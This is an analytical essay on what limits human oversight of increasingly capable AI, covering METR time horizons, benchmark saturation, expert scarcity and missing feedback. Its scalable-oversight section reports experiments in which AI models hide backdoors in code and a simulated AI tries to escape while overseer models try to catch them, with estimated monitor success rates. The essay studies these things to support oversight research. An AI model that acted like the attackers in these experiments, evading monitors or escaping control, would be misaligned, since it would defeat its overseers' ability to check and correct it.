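METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how much work an AI system can do alone. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, this time doubled every four months in METR's original chart.

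METR has had trouble keeping its measurements ahead of AI systems. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing a person on one eight-hour task takes at least eight hours of skilled work and requires successful attempts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the systems had already nearly saturated the enlarged collection, completing too many of the tasks for METR to tell how much further they could go. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

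ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The check couldn't rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could alter the doubling time too.

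Equal multiples may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for them. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A projection that counts doublings treats the two as the same.

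A more basic objection is that the tasks don't resemble ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. If he is right, the engineer's agents will finish fewer large tasks than the charts suggest, and she will keep up for longer.

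METR's November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Naam's explanation. They also matter for the dispute over expertise, because METR's staff could evidently still judge work in their own field.

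### The case for expertise

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the people who can test the best systems are running short. A test question helps to rank AI systems only if some of them get it right and others get it wrong. In their model, the value of a question is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is its difficulty, c is now the ability of the leading systems, and z is how far developers or their systems have already seen the question or prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals ability and shrinks on both sides. As c rises, easy questions become useless, and someone has to write harder ones.

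Benchmarks quickly become too easy for AI systems. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which systems surpassed human performance within 18 months. GPQA lasted somewhat longer, but still less than three years. Writing replacement questions takes deep knowledge of the subject, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all of these, and Esposito and Zhang expect each increase in difficulty to cost more than the last.

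Their evidence for the shortage comes from the pay of over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and test AI systems. The premium people earned over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The data cover only one platform. The higher pay shows that people who can do the hardest tasks are scarce at current demand, but it doesn't show whether more would come forward as pay rises, which their assumption about costs depends on.

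Recognising a fault in an AI system's answer can be easier than writing a question the best system can't answer, as it was for the physicists who repaired the condensed matter benchmark. We are therefore probably further from running out of competent judges than worn-out benchmarks suggest.

Expertise could also shrink because AI does the work on which beginners used to learn. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Gan found no effect on young people's employment in his own test, which couldn't measure hiring. His model suggests that the damage would come slowly. If a senior reviewer needs ten years of training, 3.3% of senior reviewers leave each year, and companies halve junior hiring today, the number of senior reviewers stays the same for ten years and is about 14% lower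 after 20. By contrast, the engineer in the projection runs out of hours within a year.

A shrinking supply of experts is therefore unlikely to be the first limit. Rising difficulty is a more serious candidate, because k can fall while the experts stay the same. The case for expertise would be much weaker if non-specialists using a rubric or a critic model caught as many faults in the most advanced outputs as specialists do.

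### When the system becomes more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens to oversight when the system is more capable than whoever watches it. They had AI models play four games, with one model as the overseer and another trying to get past it. They described ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

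1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so equal ratings give 50%, a deficit of 200 points gives 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives 9%.

Each model also had a general rating, based on the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how much a model's skill in each role improved with this rating. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's.

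| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

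The effect of general ability differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, the attacker gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding faults.

The estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, and using stages helps when the task itself favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, and the system is 400 points more capable than the overseer. Checking the system directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Without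 the initial advantage, direct checking succeeds 9% of the time and two stages succeed 6% of the time.

In these games the overseer gives its full attention to one case at a time, so volume plays no part. The results suggest that k falls gradually as the gap widens, with no single point at which oversight stops working. More reviewers of the same ability wouldn't fix this if they all missed the same things. It is harder to say how soon this will affect people, because Engels and colleagues used AI models as overseers and didn't place people on the scale. They also told the models to deceive, and the games are simple. The hidden faults in the code game were often obvious to humans.

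### The case for missing feedback

Volume and difficulty both grow as AI systems improve, but f can be low even before the systems improve. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment for a much stronger AI system. Evaluators may have only one report to check, plenty of time and the best experts available, and still have no safe way to find out whether the report is right.

Under Catalini and colleagues' formula, a delay can sharply raise the cost of checking. If the result takes 18 months, or about 13,000 hours, to appear, a check by a reviewer paid $60 an hour costs roughly $790,000. This figure represents the time during which she is responsible for an unnoticed error, not wages she would actually be paid for waiting. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result. But experts gain that experience from earlier results, and there are none for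 a kind of AI system that has never existed.

Progress may also be slower in such work, because developers can't easily train systems on results they don't have. METR's findings on the design of evaluations fit this. Slower progress would give evaluators more time, since fewer convincing outputs would reach them. But if systems learn to write persuasively about these subjects before they learn to be right, evaluators will have few signs that an output is wrong.

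The argument that missing feedback is the first limit reached would fail if evaluators' advance verdicts matched the results. Researchers could check this on past projects, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for AI agents, but not for systems unlike any that people have tested.

### Which limit binds in each field

These answers conflict less when we consider one kind of work at a time. The table gives the limit that seems to be reached first in each field as of late 2026, on the evidence so far. Only the software entry is based on direct measurements of review, and those measure coverage, not how many faults go undetected.

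| Field | Probable binding limit | Main reason | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Volume | Changes have multiplied faster than reviewers | Reviewers with fewer changes catch no more serious faults |
| Mathematics | Expertise and reasoning depth | Few specialists can follow a long proof in a new area | Specialists given no extra help, only more time, clear the backlog reliably |
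| Medicine | Expertise for lay evaluators, missing feedback for clinicians | Laypeople can't assess a treatment, and patients' results come late | Laypeople match clinicians, or clinicians' early verdicts reliably predict results |
| Policy advice | Missing feedback | Results take years, and nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done | Experts' early verdicts reliably predict results |
| Alignment research | Volume for code and experiments, missing feedback for conclusions about stronger systems | AI agents produce much of the work, and nobody can safely test some of the conclusions | More review time makes predictions about the next system reliable |

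In mathematics, the first limit reached could change quickly. If AI systems routinely supplied formal proofs, specialists would only need to check the theorem statements and definitions. With hundreds of manuscripts arriving at once, the limit could then become the number they have time to check.

In medicine, which limit is reached first depends on the evaluator as well as the field. A pharmacologist could correct a hospital's antibiotic rule but could not foresee how its nurses would react to warnings.

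Alignment research is the hardest to classify, because the same project can contain both kinds of work. A team might have 5,000 lines of experimental code that nobody has read and a conclusion about future systems that nobody can test. Reading the code would be worthwhile, since an error there could make the conclusion wrong, but even a perfect reading would not test the conclusion.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets, and distinguishes both from the capacity to oversee. Automation could narrow the gap if AI tools help people understand and monitor the work, or widen it if the work becomes riskier or harder to follow. A company may have enough qualified staff with enough time to check the work and still decide that checking costs too much. In that case, none of the limits in the table explains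 the unchecked work, and hiring more reviewers won't help unless the company also requires them to review it.
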